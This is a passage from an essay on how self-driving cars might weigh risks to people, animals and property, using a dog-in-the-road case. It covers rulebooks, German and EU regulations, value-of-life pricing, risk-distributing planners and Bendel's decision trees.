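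Comparing every option with the safest one removes the circle. Braking in lane carries no human risk, so the limit is 1 in 100,000. Edging over passes, swerving fails, and the car edges over. But if braking is not on the list, perhaps because the software failed to propose it, edging over becomes the safest option and the limit rises to 1.8 in 100,000. Swerving now passes, and the car swerves. Removing an option that the car was not going to take has changed what it does. Decision theorists generally regard that as a defect, and many require a rational choice to be independent of irrelevant alternatives.

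This dependence isn't obviously a defect here. If braking is impossible, a risk of 0.8 in 100,000 is unavoidable, and swerving adds only another 0.8. The dependence is more worrying in a planner that starts afresh many times a second. Once the car has begun to edge over, braking in its original lane may no longer be possible. The planner then measures the added risk from edging over instead of from braking, and lets the car swerve. In two steps, the car reaches a risk of 1.6 in 100,000, which the same rule rejected at the start. A designer could prevent this by making the software keep the limit it calculated when the dog first appeared. It would be harder to stop a manufacturer from loosening the rule by shipping software that proposes fewer safe paths, since the published tolerance would stay the same.

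### Goodall's staged proposal

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, proposed introducing ethical rules for crashes in three phases, as the technology for each became available. In the first phase, which needed only existing technology, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on a few widely accepted priorities: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and the most vulnerable road users come first. The rules would be public, partly to stop carmakers from giving their own passengers too much protection.

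When the priorities did not settle the choice, for instance because two options led to similar injuries, the car would use a numerical safety metric. Goodall suggested starting from the estimates medicine uses to value life and choose transplant recipients. He wanted the metric to be independent of insurance practice, because a car that minimised insurance costs would aim for the cheaper of two vehicles. If no rule covered the situation, or the rules conflicted, the car should "brake and evade".

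In the second phase, a learning system would handle situations that the rules did not cover, within the limits set by the first phase's rules. People would score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes, without the time pressure of a real one. In the third phase, the car would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that people could find out why it had behaved badly and correct it.

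The order of the phases is sensible, because a learning system that goes wrong can do only as much damage as the written limits allow. But the priorities rank outcomes, and a car has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In one of Goodall's examples, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. Hitting the bus head-on would cause a moderate crash. Trying to squeeze past it would probably cause a severe crash, with a small chance of avoiding one. The rule "injury is preferable to death" doesn't specify how much extra risk of death is acceptable for a chance of avoiding a crash.

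The list leaves out animals too. If the dog counts as property, its death matters only when the options are equal for people, and if it counts as nothing, its death never matters. "Brake and evade" gives little help in the dog case, because evading the dog endangers people. The default does at least guarantee that the car does something, whereas Asimov's laws left Speedy stuck.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described a more general way to write priorities down, which they used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with 0 meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers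 to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still acts to make it gentler. Censi and colleagues paid particular attention to what a car should do when it has to break a rule.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x breaks some higher-priority rule less badly. If the rules have a single order from most to least important, with no ties, this is the same as a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adds that ordinary weighted sums correspond to giving all the rules equal rank.

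A rulebook can also leave two rules unordered. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives property safety and animal safety as an example of rules that are not comparable. In the dog case, if braking and hitting the parked car are equally safe for people, such a rulebook permits either. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because they think a specification should not dictate details that nobody cares about. But many people care about the dog, and leaving the two rules unordered lets the manufacturer decide what happens to it.

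Putting animals and property at equal rank does not settle the matter either. Censi and colleagues show that two rules of equal rank, r₁ and r₂, still leave some outcomes incomparable until a developer merges them into one, for example as

a·r₁ + b·r₂

where a and b are positive numbers. If r₁ measures harm to animals and r₂ measures property damage, the ratio of a to b is the missing exchange rate.

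Another test used an unavoidable collision at nearly the same distance as the dog. The planner of a small electric car travelling at 9.5 m/s was given two simulated vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. Ranking blame above the force of the impact therefore led to a faster collision, so stating a ranking explicitly in a rulebook does not ensure that it is a good one.

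A developer can order two unordered rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the list and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues wanted something like this, with national or global regulations, rather than engineers, setting the priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public debate. They considered every priority below human safety open for discussion.

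The production software at nuTonomy had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They gave "do not scare farm animals" as an example of a rule for a rare case. The same ranking may not suit every vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, allows an ambulance on duty to rank progress above keeping to its side of the road. It also includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of rule groups to fit people's stated preferences as closely as possible.

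The original rulebooks compared outcomes after the event, when everybody knows what happened. Wongpiromsarn extended them to planning under uncertainty by giving each rule a fixed threshold γ. If ρ is the risk that an option breaks the rule, its score on that rule is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

so every option at or below the threshold scores 0 and ties. Wongpiromsarn proved that this never produces a circle. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the three options in the variant case score 0, 0 and 0.6. Braking and edging over tie, the dog's interests favour edging over, and the car edges over whether or not braking is on the list.

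A fixed threshold avoids both problems with tolerance, but the rule becomes strict again when every option is over the threshold. On an icy road, braking might carry a human risk of 3 in 100,000 and swerving into the parked car a risk of 3.1 in 100,000. Both are over the threshold, so the car must brake, and the dog probably dies for a difference of one in a million. A tolerance measured from the safest option would treat the two as equal. The choice between the methods depends on whether the limit should apply to the total risk or only to the risk the car adds to spare the dog. The added risk seems closer to what people would want to know about a swerve, though limiting it this way needs the safeguard against creeping upwards.

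Wongpiromsarn also shows how much a car's behaviour depends on the threshold, even when the priorities stay the same, with pedestrians at the top. A car doing 15 metres per second approaches some pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step out. If it keeps going, the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000. The car does keep going if its designer accepts that chance. Otherwise it either stops or moves a metre sideways, depending on a second threshold for leaving the lane. If risk is measured only by the worst case, some thresholds make the car slow down gently. That makes the worst collision milder but raises the chance of a collision to 1 in 100, because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

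### The German rules

The best-known official ranking comes from Germany. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), 14 experts led by a former constitutional judge, wrote 20 rules for the federal transport ministry. Rule 7 gives human life top priority in dangerous situations that precautions have failed to prevent. Designers must program the car to "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent personal injury.

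The rule puts people above both animals and property. In a later passage, highly developed animals always take priority over simple, calculable damage to property, but only if personal injury "can be ruled out". Swerving into the soft hedge meets that condition, because it leaves a few scratches and endangers nobody. None of the three options in the dog case meets it, since even braking carries a risk of 1 in a million. Taken literally, the condition means that animals would almost never take priority over property on a road with people on it. The experts presumably meant that injury should be very unlikely, but they gave no figure. They also did not define which animals are highly developed.

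The word "prevented" has the same difficulty. Braking instead of hitting the parked car lowers the probability of a death by 9 in a million, which is not preventing an injury in any ordinary sense. If every reduction in risk counts as prevention, the seventh rule is a strict ranking and the car must brake. If only near-certain injuries count, the rule doesn't apply to the dog case.

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, turned the German rule into a formula that shows how much readings of the rule differ. They define the cost of an action as the number of people it is guaranteed to kill, minus the number that the car cannot avoid killing. If four actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the rule requires an action with a cost of 0. At least one action always has that cost, so the car always has a permitted action. In the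 dog case, no option is guaranteed to kill anyone, so all three have a cost of 0 and the formula would permit the car to enter the oncoming lane.

The Ethics Commission had doubts about its own ranking for a different reason. Damage to property can hurt people later, for example if a tanker spills its oil or a crash brings down a city's power grid. A car designed to minimise injuries would have to predict such consequences. The Commission adopted the general rule anyway, because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. The tanker example still fits a ranking that puts people first if the top tier includes harm to people caused by property damage. Such harm is easy to include in the definition of H(x), but very hard for a car to estimate in half a second.

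Germany put part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each one is and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every alternative endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

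The statute is less specific than the 2017 report. It gives human life the highest priority but does not rank animals and property, and "importance" could mean a ranking or a set of weights. It also does not mention minor injuries, so it leaves open whether a car may bruise a passenger to save a dog, which the report's seventh rule would forbid.

Some of the law's other provisions could help investigators. The government's bill to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, requires manufacturers to make a binding declaration that each vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. The vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and give it to the authorities when they need it for oversight. An official could therefore find out that a car had swerved around a dog, but neither duty requires the manufacturer to state how much risk to people the car was designed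 to accept when swerving.

### EU, UN and British rules

The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, require a driving system to give the highest priority to protecting human life. As in Germany, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not put the people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, so a car in the dog case could not give less weight to the danger to somebody in the oncoming lane.

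These performance requirements do not rank animals against property. The guidance on testing lists animals among the objects that may be in the lane, moving into it or at the roadside. A table of sample responses, such as yielding, slowing down or stopping, covers other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but not animals. A manufacturer may therefore have to show that its car can deal with a dog in the road without having to show what harm or damage the car would cause to avoid hitting it.

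The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left those priorities unchanged. Its main effect is to let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, where the previous limit was 1,500 registrations of each type a year. At speeds up to 30 km/h, such a car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object the car has to react to, and the definition refers to the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect, so the car may not have to react to a cat. If the system is meant to work without occupants, it must not operate while a person or an animal is inside. The amendment therefore explicitly protects animals inside the car, but presumably treats an animal in its path as an obstacle.

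UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid unreasonable risk to vehicle occupants and other road users. It does not rank animals and property. A wider UN framework was still evolving in March 2026, when the European Commission gave alignment with it as a reason for changing several definitions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not rank people, animals and property. In 2025 the government said it hoped to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. Comparing self-driving vehicles with good drivers works well for overall safety, because crash statistics exist for both. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether to swerve for a dog, since careful and competent drivers might disagree.

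None of these rules sets a level below which a risk to people no longer takes priority over an animal. The closest is a footnote in the EU rules on EUR-Lex, which suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving for new systems. Steering into the parked car carries as much risk as that limit allows for 100 hours of driving. But the limit applies to all driving, and emergencies are rare. If a car faced the dog case once every 10,000 hours, always hitting the parked car instead of braking would use up less than 1% of the limit. Always taking the oncoming lane would use up about a fifth, so a manufacturer could choose the most dangerous option every time and still meet the limit.

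## Weighing: putting life, animals and property on one scale

A ranking with a tolerance needs a cut-off for how much extra risk to people is acceptable for an animal's sake. An expected-cost rule does without the cut-off by giving every harm a price in the same currency. The car then takes the option with the lowest expected cost. In the dog case, the expected cost of an option x is

C(x) = H(x) × L + D(x) × d + P(x)

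where H(x) and P(x) are the human risk and the expected property damage, as in the ranking, L is the price of a human death, D(x) is the probability that the dog dies, and d is the price of the dog's death.

The car predicts the probabilities itself, and repair bills give a fair estimate of P(x). Designers or officials have to choose the two prices in advance.

### The price of a human life

Governments already use a figure of this kind, called the value of a statistical life. *Monetizing Bowser* (Carlson, Haeder and colleagues, 2020) explains that economists derive it mainly from the extra pay workers demand for riskier jobs, or from surveys of what people would pay for safety devices. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,400 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. On average, one more of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra $14 million,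 which is the value of a statistical life. This figure describes how the workers trade money against small risks, not a sum for which any of them agreed to die.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The current figure comes from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect in March 2026. The method has not changed since 2013, so the whole increase reflects higher prices and real incomes. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* also covers the value of preventing injuries, which the dog case leaves out for simplicity.

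Officials do not all agree on the number. In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children. W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School replied that there was "no sound rationale" for the Commission's approach. The Commission has since dropped the guidance (Federal Register, 2026).

Some people object that a life should have no price. I. J. Good replied that money spent on saving one life can't be spent elsewhere, where it might save more lives. This is a good argument when a government is deciding which junctions to rebuild. It applies less well to a car, because if the car avoids a $9,000 repair, the money stays with an owner or an insurer and probably saves nobody.

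A manufacturer that refuses to put a dollar value on human life still implies one by how it programs its cars. Steering into the parked car instead of the oncoming lane costs $8,000 more and lowers the risk of a human death by 190 in a million. A manufacturer that programs its cars to do this is acting as if a life were worth at least $8,000 ÷ 0.00019, or about $42 million.

It seems more troubling that the people who bear the risk in the dog case don't benefit from it. Carlson and colleagues think economists accept the value of a statistical life partly because it is based on what people will pay to avoid risks to themselves. A worker in a dangerous job gets higher wages in return for the risk, but a driver in the oncoming lane gets nothing for bearing a risk that protects somebody else's dog.

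### The price of a dog

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its rules on animal food in 2015, its analysts used a value of $2,434 for pet dogs and cats, based on a survey about paying for veterinary visits. Carlson and colleagues objected that the survey asked about animals that were already ill. They wanted a figure for dogs calculated the same way as the one for people, so they used a method called contingent valuation, asking owners what they would pay to lower a healthy dog's risk of dying.

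Carlson and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American dog owners in May 2018 and analysed the answers of the 4,682 who kept their dogs mainly as pets. Each owner imagined a new strain of canine influenza that gave their dog a 12% chance of dying over the next year. In the basic version, a vaccine would cut this to 2%. The researchers asked whether the owner would pay a price drawn at random from between $5 and $3,000. People can overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, so the researchers counted a yes only if the owner rated their certainty at 8 or more out of 10.

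They estimated that owners would pay $676 on average, based on how acceptance fell as the price rose. The vaccine lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so the value of a statistical dog's life is $676 ÷ 0.10 = $6,760. But they recommended $10,000, "a very round number", because they thought the direct estimate was probably too low. Owners who found both the influenza and the vaccine believable gave answers that implied $12,700. Counting every yes, however uncertain, would have nearly doubled the direct estimate. Owners in another group, whose vaccine only cut the risk to 6%, would pay $603, which implies a value of $10,050.

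That last result may also mean that some owners were paying for the idea of a vaccine rather than for a particular reduction in risk. A vaccine that removes six-tenths as much risk should be worth about six-tenths as much, or $406, but owners offered nearly the full amount. The estimates are imprecise enough that this could be due to chance. Richer owners were also no more willing to pay than poorer ones, which made Carlson and colleagues somewhat concerned that people hadn't treated the question as a real purchase.

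The estimate also depends on an assumption about the owners willing to pay the most. About 14% of those offered prices between $2,500 and $3,000 still said yes, and nobody knows how much more they would have paid. Carlson and colleagues capped the amount at $15,000. A cap of $10,000 gives a value of $5,010, and a cap of $20,000 gives $8,320. It is a careful first estimate, but a car that used $10,000 would rely on a figure that could easily be $5,000 or $15,000 instead.

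The method also counts only what a dog is worth to its owner, but a dog's death is a loss to the dog too. Carlson and colleagues expected some people who accept the value of a statistical life to reject their value for a dog's life for this reason. They replied that young children don't pay for their own safety either, and economists use their parents' payments instead. But nobody thinks an orphan's life is worth less because there are no parents to survey. A stray dog has no owner, so its price under this method would be zero, although being run over is just as bad for a stray as for a pet. The animal advocate Winograd welcomed the $10,000 figure as far better than a rescued dog's market value of about $30, but considered it inadequate.

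### The dog case in dollars

With $14 million for a human life and $10,000 for the dog, the three options cost:

| Option | Human risk | Dog | Property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | $14 | $6,000 | $500 | $6,514 |
| Steer into a parked car | $140 | $0 | $9,000 | $9,140 |
| Steer into the oncoming lane | $2,800 | $0 | $1,000 | $3,800 |

The car steers into the oncoming lane to spare the dog, at a 1 in 5,000 risk of killing somebody. A strict ranking would have ruled this out. Over 100,000 such cases, swerving saves 60,000 dogs, which the formula values at $600 million, and kills about 20 people, whom it values at $280 million.

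Many people will see this as a reason to reject the rule. It may only be a reason to reject the inputs, because fairly small changes reverse the answer:

- If the dog is worth less than about $5,500, the car brakes. The lowest of the estimates from Carlson and colleagues is below that, and so is the FDA's figure.
- If a human life is worth more than about $27.6 million, the car brakes.
- If the risk in the oncoming lane is 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 5,000, that option costs $6,600 and the car brakes. A car with half a second to look is unlikely to know which of the two figures is right.

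The Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposal to double the figure for children would have changed the outcome, because doubling $14 million gives $28 million, just above the threshold. A car using the higher figure would brake if it classified the person at risk in the oncoming lane as a child, and swerve if it classified them as an adult. The German and EU rules against weighing people by personal characteristics would presumably forbid this.

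Steering into the parked car is never the cheapest option at these prices. Even if the oncoming lane is unavailable and the car treats the remaining human risks as equal, hitting the parked car costs less than braking only if the dog is valued at more than about $14,200 (the extra $8,500 of damage divided by 0.6). At the recommended value of $10,000, the car brakes and probably kills the dog.

The price for a human life also suits this case better than the price for a dog's life. Both come from small or moderate changes in risk, and Carlson and colleagues warn that people may pay much more to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. In their example, someone might spend only a limited amount on making a grandmother's house safer, but everything they have on keeping her alive after a fall. The human risk in the dog case is small and falls on a stranger, and the value of a statistical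 life is meant for that kind of risk. The dog, however, is in plain view and more likely than not to die. Weimer and Vining (2024), in *You Bet Your (Dog's) Life*, present the dog figure as a price for judging regulations, and using it for one dog 12 metres away is a stretch. The right figure for that dog might well be higher, which would strengthen the case for swerving into the oncoming lane.

Designers who like the arithmetic but not the result can first exclude any option above a set level of risk. At a limit of 10 in a million, only braking and hitting the parked car remain, and braking is cheaper. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default in a crash and not swerve, partly because philosophers have never found a widely accepted explanation of when it is permissible to redirect a danger towards somebody else. Under either policy the prices matter less,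 because a person has already excluded the option that puts strangers at the greatest risk.

### When protection makes someone a cheaper target

Pricing harms creates a different problem when a car must hit one of two people, because those who had paid for protection would be more likely to be hit. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises the cost of the damage would hit the rider with the helmet, who is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury. Similarly, a car that had to hit one of two vehicles would choose the one with the better safety rating.

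The obvious remedy is to leave helmets out of the calculation. The rule then no longer minimises expected harm, because the car treats both riders as equally vulnerable and will sometimes hit the one without a helmet. Many people would accept the extra harm for the sake of fairness.

It is hard to remove the problem completely. Geisslinger and colleagues gave their planner no information about helmets, but its estimate of harm depends on mass, because people in a heavier vehicle suffer a smaller change of speed in a crash. If a 1,500 kg car hits another of the same weight, each takes half of the impact speed. If it hits a 2,500 kg vehicle, that vehicle takes only three-eighths. The people in the heavy vehicle therefore count as less exposed to harm, just like the rider in the helmet. (The planner also counts harm to its own occupants, who come off worse against the heavier vehicle, so it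 would not necessarily aim for it.)

The dog case doesn't involve such a choice between people, but valuing animals by what their owners would pay has a similar effect. In the survey, owners with pet insurance or a prepaid veterinary plan were generally willing to pay more for the vaccine, so a car with enough information would protect their dogs first.

### Buchanan's score card

A simpler scheme uses points instead of dollars. Buchanan (2015), in *The ethical dilemmas of the driverless car*, listed three ways to program a car's choice. The car could minimise injuries, counting every living thing equally, minimise injuries to children, or give each kind of victim a score and take the route with the lowest total. In the version the World Economic Forum republished as *Should we trust driverless cars to keep us out of danger?*, a human scores 10, a cat 4, a dog 2 and a horse 1. The version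 on the science news site Phys.org has the same animal scores but gives a human 20. Buchanan offered the numbers as an illustration and did not defend them.

Buchanan pointed out that a big group of dogs would outrank two cats. A big enough group of animals would also outrank a person. If a human scores 10, it would take six dogs, three cats or eleven horses. If a human scores 20, it would take eleven dogs. The card has no entry for chickens, but at a hundredth of a point each, a lorry carrying 5,000 of them would count for as much as five people scored at 10.

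The scores also allow surprisingly high risks to people. Buchanan's card doesn't include probabilities, but the scores can be multiplied by them. Braking in the dog case scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the dog. A swerve that is certain to save the dog scores 10 times the probability that it kills a person, so the car would swerve unless that probability was about 12% or more. With the dollar prices, the car would stay out of the oncoming lane if the risk of a death was above about 1 in 2,500.

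The dollar prices only change how many animals it takes to outweigh a person. At $14 million per person and $10,000 per dog, the formula treats 1,400 dogs as equal to one human being. A fleet of cars can meet that many dogs over the years. In the totals above, entering the oncoming lane saves roughly 3,000 dogs for each additional person it kills. Anyone who would never sacrifice a person for a large group of animals also has to reject a policy of entering the oncoming lane, even though no single crash involves more than one dog.

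Any rule that adds up fixed, positive scores will have this feature. A strict ranking avoids it, but almost never protects the animal. A cap on how much animals can count in total would also avoid it, but once the total reached the cap, the rule would give no weight to sparing one more.

### Spreading risk in ordinary driving

Expected-cost calculations can guide a car all the time, though they are usually explained with emergencies. The Munich planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses them this way for risks to people. Its harm score is based on American crash records and reflects the chance of a serious injury, given the speeds, masses, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle.

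The planner does not just add up the risks. Its risk cost for a path is

J = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

where the w's are weights and the four terms are:

- B, the average risk across all road users
- E, the average difference in risk between one road user and another
- M, the worst harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely
- R, a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they have broken a traffic rule.

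The discount is always less than the person's full risk, so the planner never ignores a careless pedestrian completely.

Suppose a car is passing a cyclist. This example uses only B and E, weighted equally, and its risks are invented and given in units of 1 in 100,000.

| Path | Risk to the car's occupant | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
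| Pass wide | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Pass very wide | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A planner that minimised average risk would pass close and leave most of the danger to the cyclist. The equality term prevents this, but it also ranks passing very wide as the best path, even though that puts the car's occupant at more risk than passing wide and makes the cyclist no safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two road users and equal weights, levelling down always lowers the sum, because raising the safer person's risk by one unit adds half a unit to the average and takes a whole unit off the difference. For two people, giving equality less than half the weight of the average would solve this problem.

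Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the planner used these principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict in certain scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues left the final weights to a social consensus.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, using equal weights. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which counted only risks to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one and put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. The simulated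 crashes only partly supported this. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were too few crashes to show a difference.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the first three cost terms to train a driving agent by trial and error. The agent earned rewards for progress and smooth driving, and its training set a limit on the total ethical cost. It practised in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded, and Li and Okhrin then tested it on 75 new ones. With the strictest of three limits, the average risk scores were:

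| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no risk cost) | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement for other people came from making the car account for its own risk, because avoiding a crash also protects whoever the car would have hit. Counting everyone's risk helped other people further and, at this limit, made the car itself safer too. At the loosest limit, the car was slightly safer when it counted only its own risk. In one scene, the car had caught up with a cyclist on a two-lane road with congested oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind.

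Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have calculated that its manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot predict it. Their planner estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. In a merging test, the car took a narrow gap when others could predict its path well, and waited for a larger one when they could not. A purely altruistic version, which ignored the risk to the car itself, had the highest overall risk because it put the car's occupants in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

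None of these planners accounts for animals, and adding the dog to the list of road users would not work well. The equality term would penalise a large gap between the dog's risk and a person's, which could lead the planner to endanger the person to narrow the gap. Animals would need a smaller weight or a separate term.

### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

These planners are relevant to Templeton's objection that dilemmas are too rare to deserve much attention. Li and Okhrin make a version of this objection themselves, warning that attention to rare, extreme cases can obscure everyday decisions such as how closely to follow and when to yield. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, the Munich university's institute for AI ethics, similarly points out that routine decisions about braking and distance determine who is exposed to more risk.

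They are right about where most of the risk is, but trade-offs are still necessary. Goodall answered that driving always involves risk, and that any decision that moves risk from one person to another is an ethical one. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room is making such a decision. Animals are not an especially rare hazard, either. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes involving wildlife in the United States in 2000, more than twice the number involving pedestrians and cyclists combined.

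*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite view of ordinary driving. It argues that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, by slowing down or leaving more room, so it needs rules for competing claims only in abnormal situations, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre. This is plausible if a claim to safety is a claim to get home unhurt, because on nearly every trip everybody does, but less plausible if people also have a claim to low risk. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations of ordinary turns and merges, changing whose risk the car counted still moved risk from some people to others. Evans and colleagues could reply that everybody's risk was low enough, but somebody would have to set that threshold.

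In the dog case, a car doing 40 km/h would have stopped in time, but driving a kilometre at 40 km/h instead of 50 takes 18 seconds longer. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (another invented figure), the delay costs 10 cents. At the prices used above, a car that always brakes loses $6,514 each time it meets the dog at 50 km/h. The lower speed is therefore worthwhile if the dog case happens more than once in about 65,000 km on such streets, even before counting the other crashes it would prevent. If the dog's life is worth nothing, the loss is only $514, and the dog case would have to happen more than once in about 5,000 km. So setting the speed limit requires a price for the dog, just as deciding whether to swerve does.

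## Decision trees, competing duties and simulated outcomes

A ranking or a set of prices compares harms, but a machine also needs a procedure for choosing an action from what its sensors detect. Between about 2006 and 2017, researchers worked out three procedures in detail and tried two on real robots. Oliver Bendel drew trees of yes-or-no questions. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson had a computer infer a rule from cases that ethicists had judged. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that simulate the result of each possible action before choosing one.

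### Bendel's decision trees

A decision tree starts with a question, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel annotates the questions with written reasons, which must include moral ones and may also include cost or safety. The designer picks one task, lists the actions the machine could end up taking, adds questions and reasons until they fit together, and finally checks the tree for loops and dead ends. About 10 to 20 questions is manageable.

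The clearest example is LADYBIRD, a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, explains the tree and the thinking behind it, which comes to roughly this:

| Question | If no | If yes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something in the way? | Keep vacuuming | Next question | Cleaning is the machine's job |
| Is it an animal? | Check other things, such as its size | Next question | Many people think it wrong to kill harmless animals |
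| Is it small enough to suck in? | No need to stop | Next question | The suction can't harm a cat |
| Is it a kind to spare? | Vacuum it up | Stop, and alert the user if necessary | Ladybirds are slow, well liked and useful against aphids |

The input comes from a colour sensor, software that detects spots, and image recognition for the whole animal. The robot needs all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

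The last question causes trouble because some people fetch the vacuum cleaner specifically to get rid of spiders. Bendel notes that LADYBIRD would suit them, since it makes an exception for spiders, but admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. The proposed solution is to sell different models with clear labels and let buyers follow their own morality, as they do with fair-trade goods. This is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, which puts nobody outside the household at risk, but it would not work for a car, which can endanger other people on the road who did not choose the model.

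In the 2017 paper, LADYBIRD was still a design with no reported trials, and students were due to build a prototype. Bendel thought robot lawnmowers could spare animals in a similar way, although a lawn is more complex than a floor. Some outdoor machines already existed as prototypes, including wind turbines that stop when flocks of birds approach and mowers that work with drones to spare fawns.

Bendel also drew a decision tree for a car that meets people and animals. The first step is to check whether an object is less than 40 metres ahead. If it is a human being, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the response depends on the species. The car should avoid hitting larger animals, and rare species get special consideration. Insects and molluscs are exempt, because a car that braked for every insect might make no progress in summer. The car brakes for anything else big enough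 to damage it or endanger its passengers.

Bendel acknowledged that a formula should replace the fixed 40 metres. With the braking figures from the dog case, a car travelling at about 83 km/h can stop within 40 metres. At 30 km/h it needs only about 7 metres, so the decision tree would make it brake far too early.

In the dog case, the tree makes the car brake. A strict ranking gives the same result, but the tree reaches it without comparing any risks. The tree covers only braking, so steering into the parked car is not an option. A reader who checked every question and reason in the tree could still miss this, because the designer excluded steering before drawing the first branch.

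The tree also needs definite inputs, but sensor readings are uncertain. Suppose the camera software gives a 70% chance that a dark shape is a heap of leaves and a 30% chance that it is a hedgehog. If the software passes on only the more likely label, the car takes the branch for lifeless objects and ignores the 30% chance that it is a hedgehog. Bendel listed uncertain measurements and people who deliberately fool the cameras among the drawbacks, and suggested trying Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities.

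Bendel also worried that morality involves more than measuring things and working through a list. Many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and a decision tree based only on size and rarity ignores that feeling. Bendel saw some benefit in ignoring it, since ugly animals can deserve protection too. Critics who disagree with the tree can point to the question they would change.

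### The Andersons' systems of duties

The designer of a decision tree has to settle every conflict by hand. The Andersons, a philosopher and a computer scientist, wanted a computer to find the rule for settling conflicts. They started from prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who developed the idea, left the weighing to intuition, which a machine cannot use.

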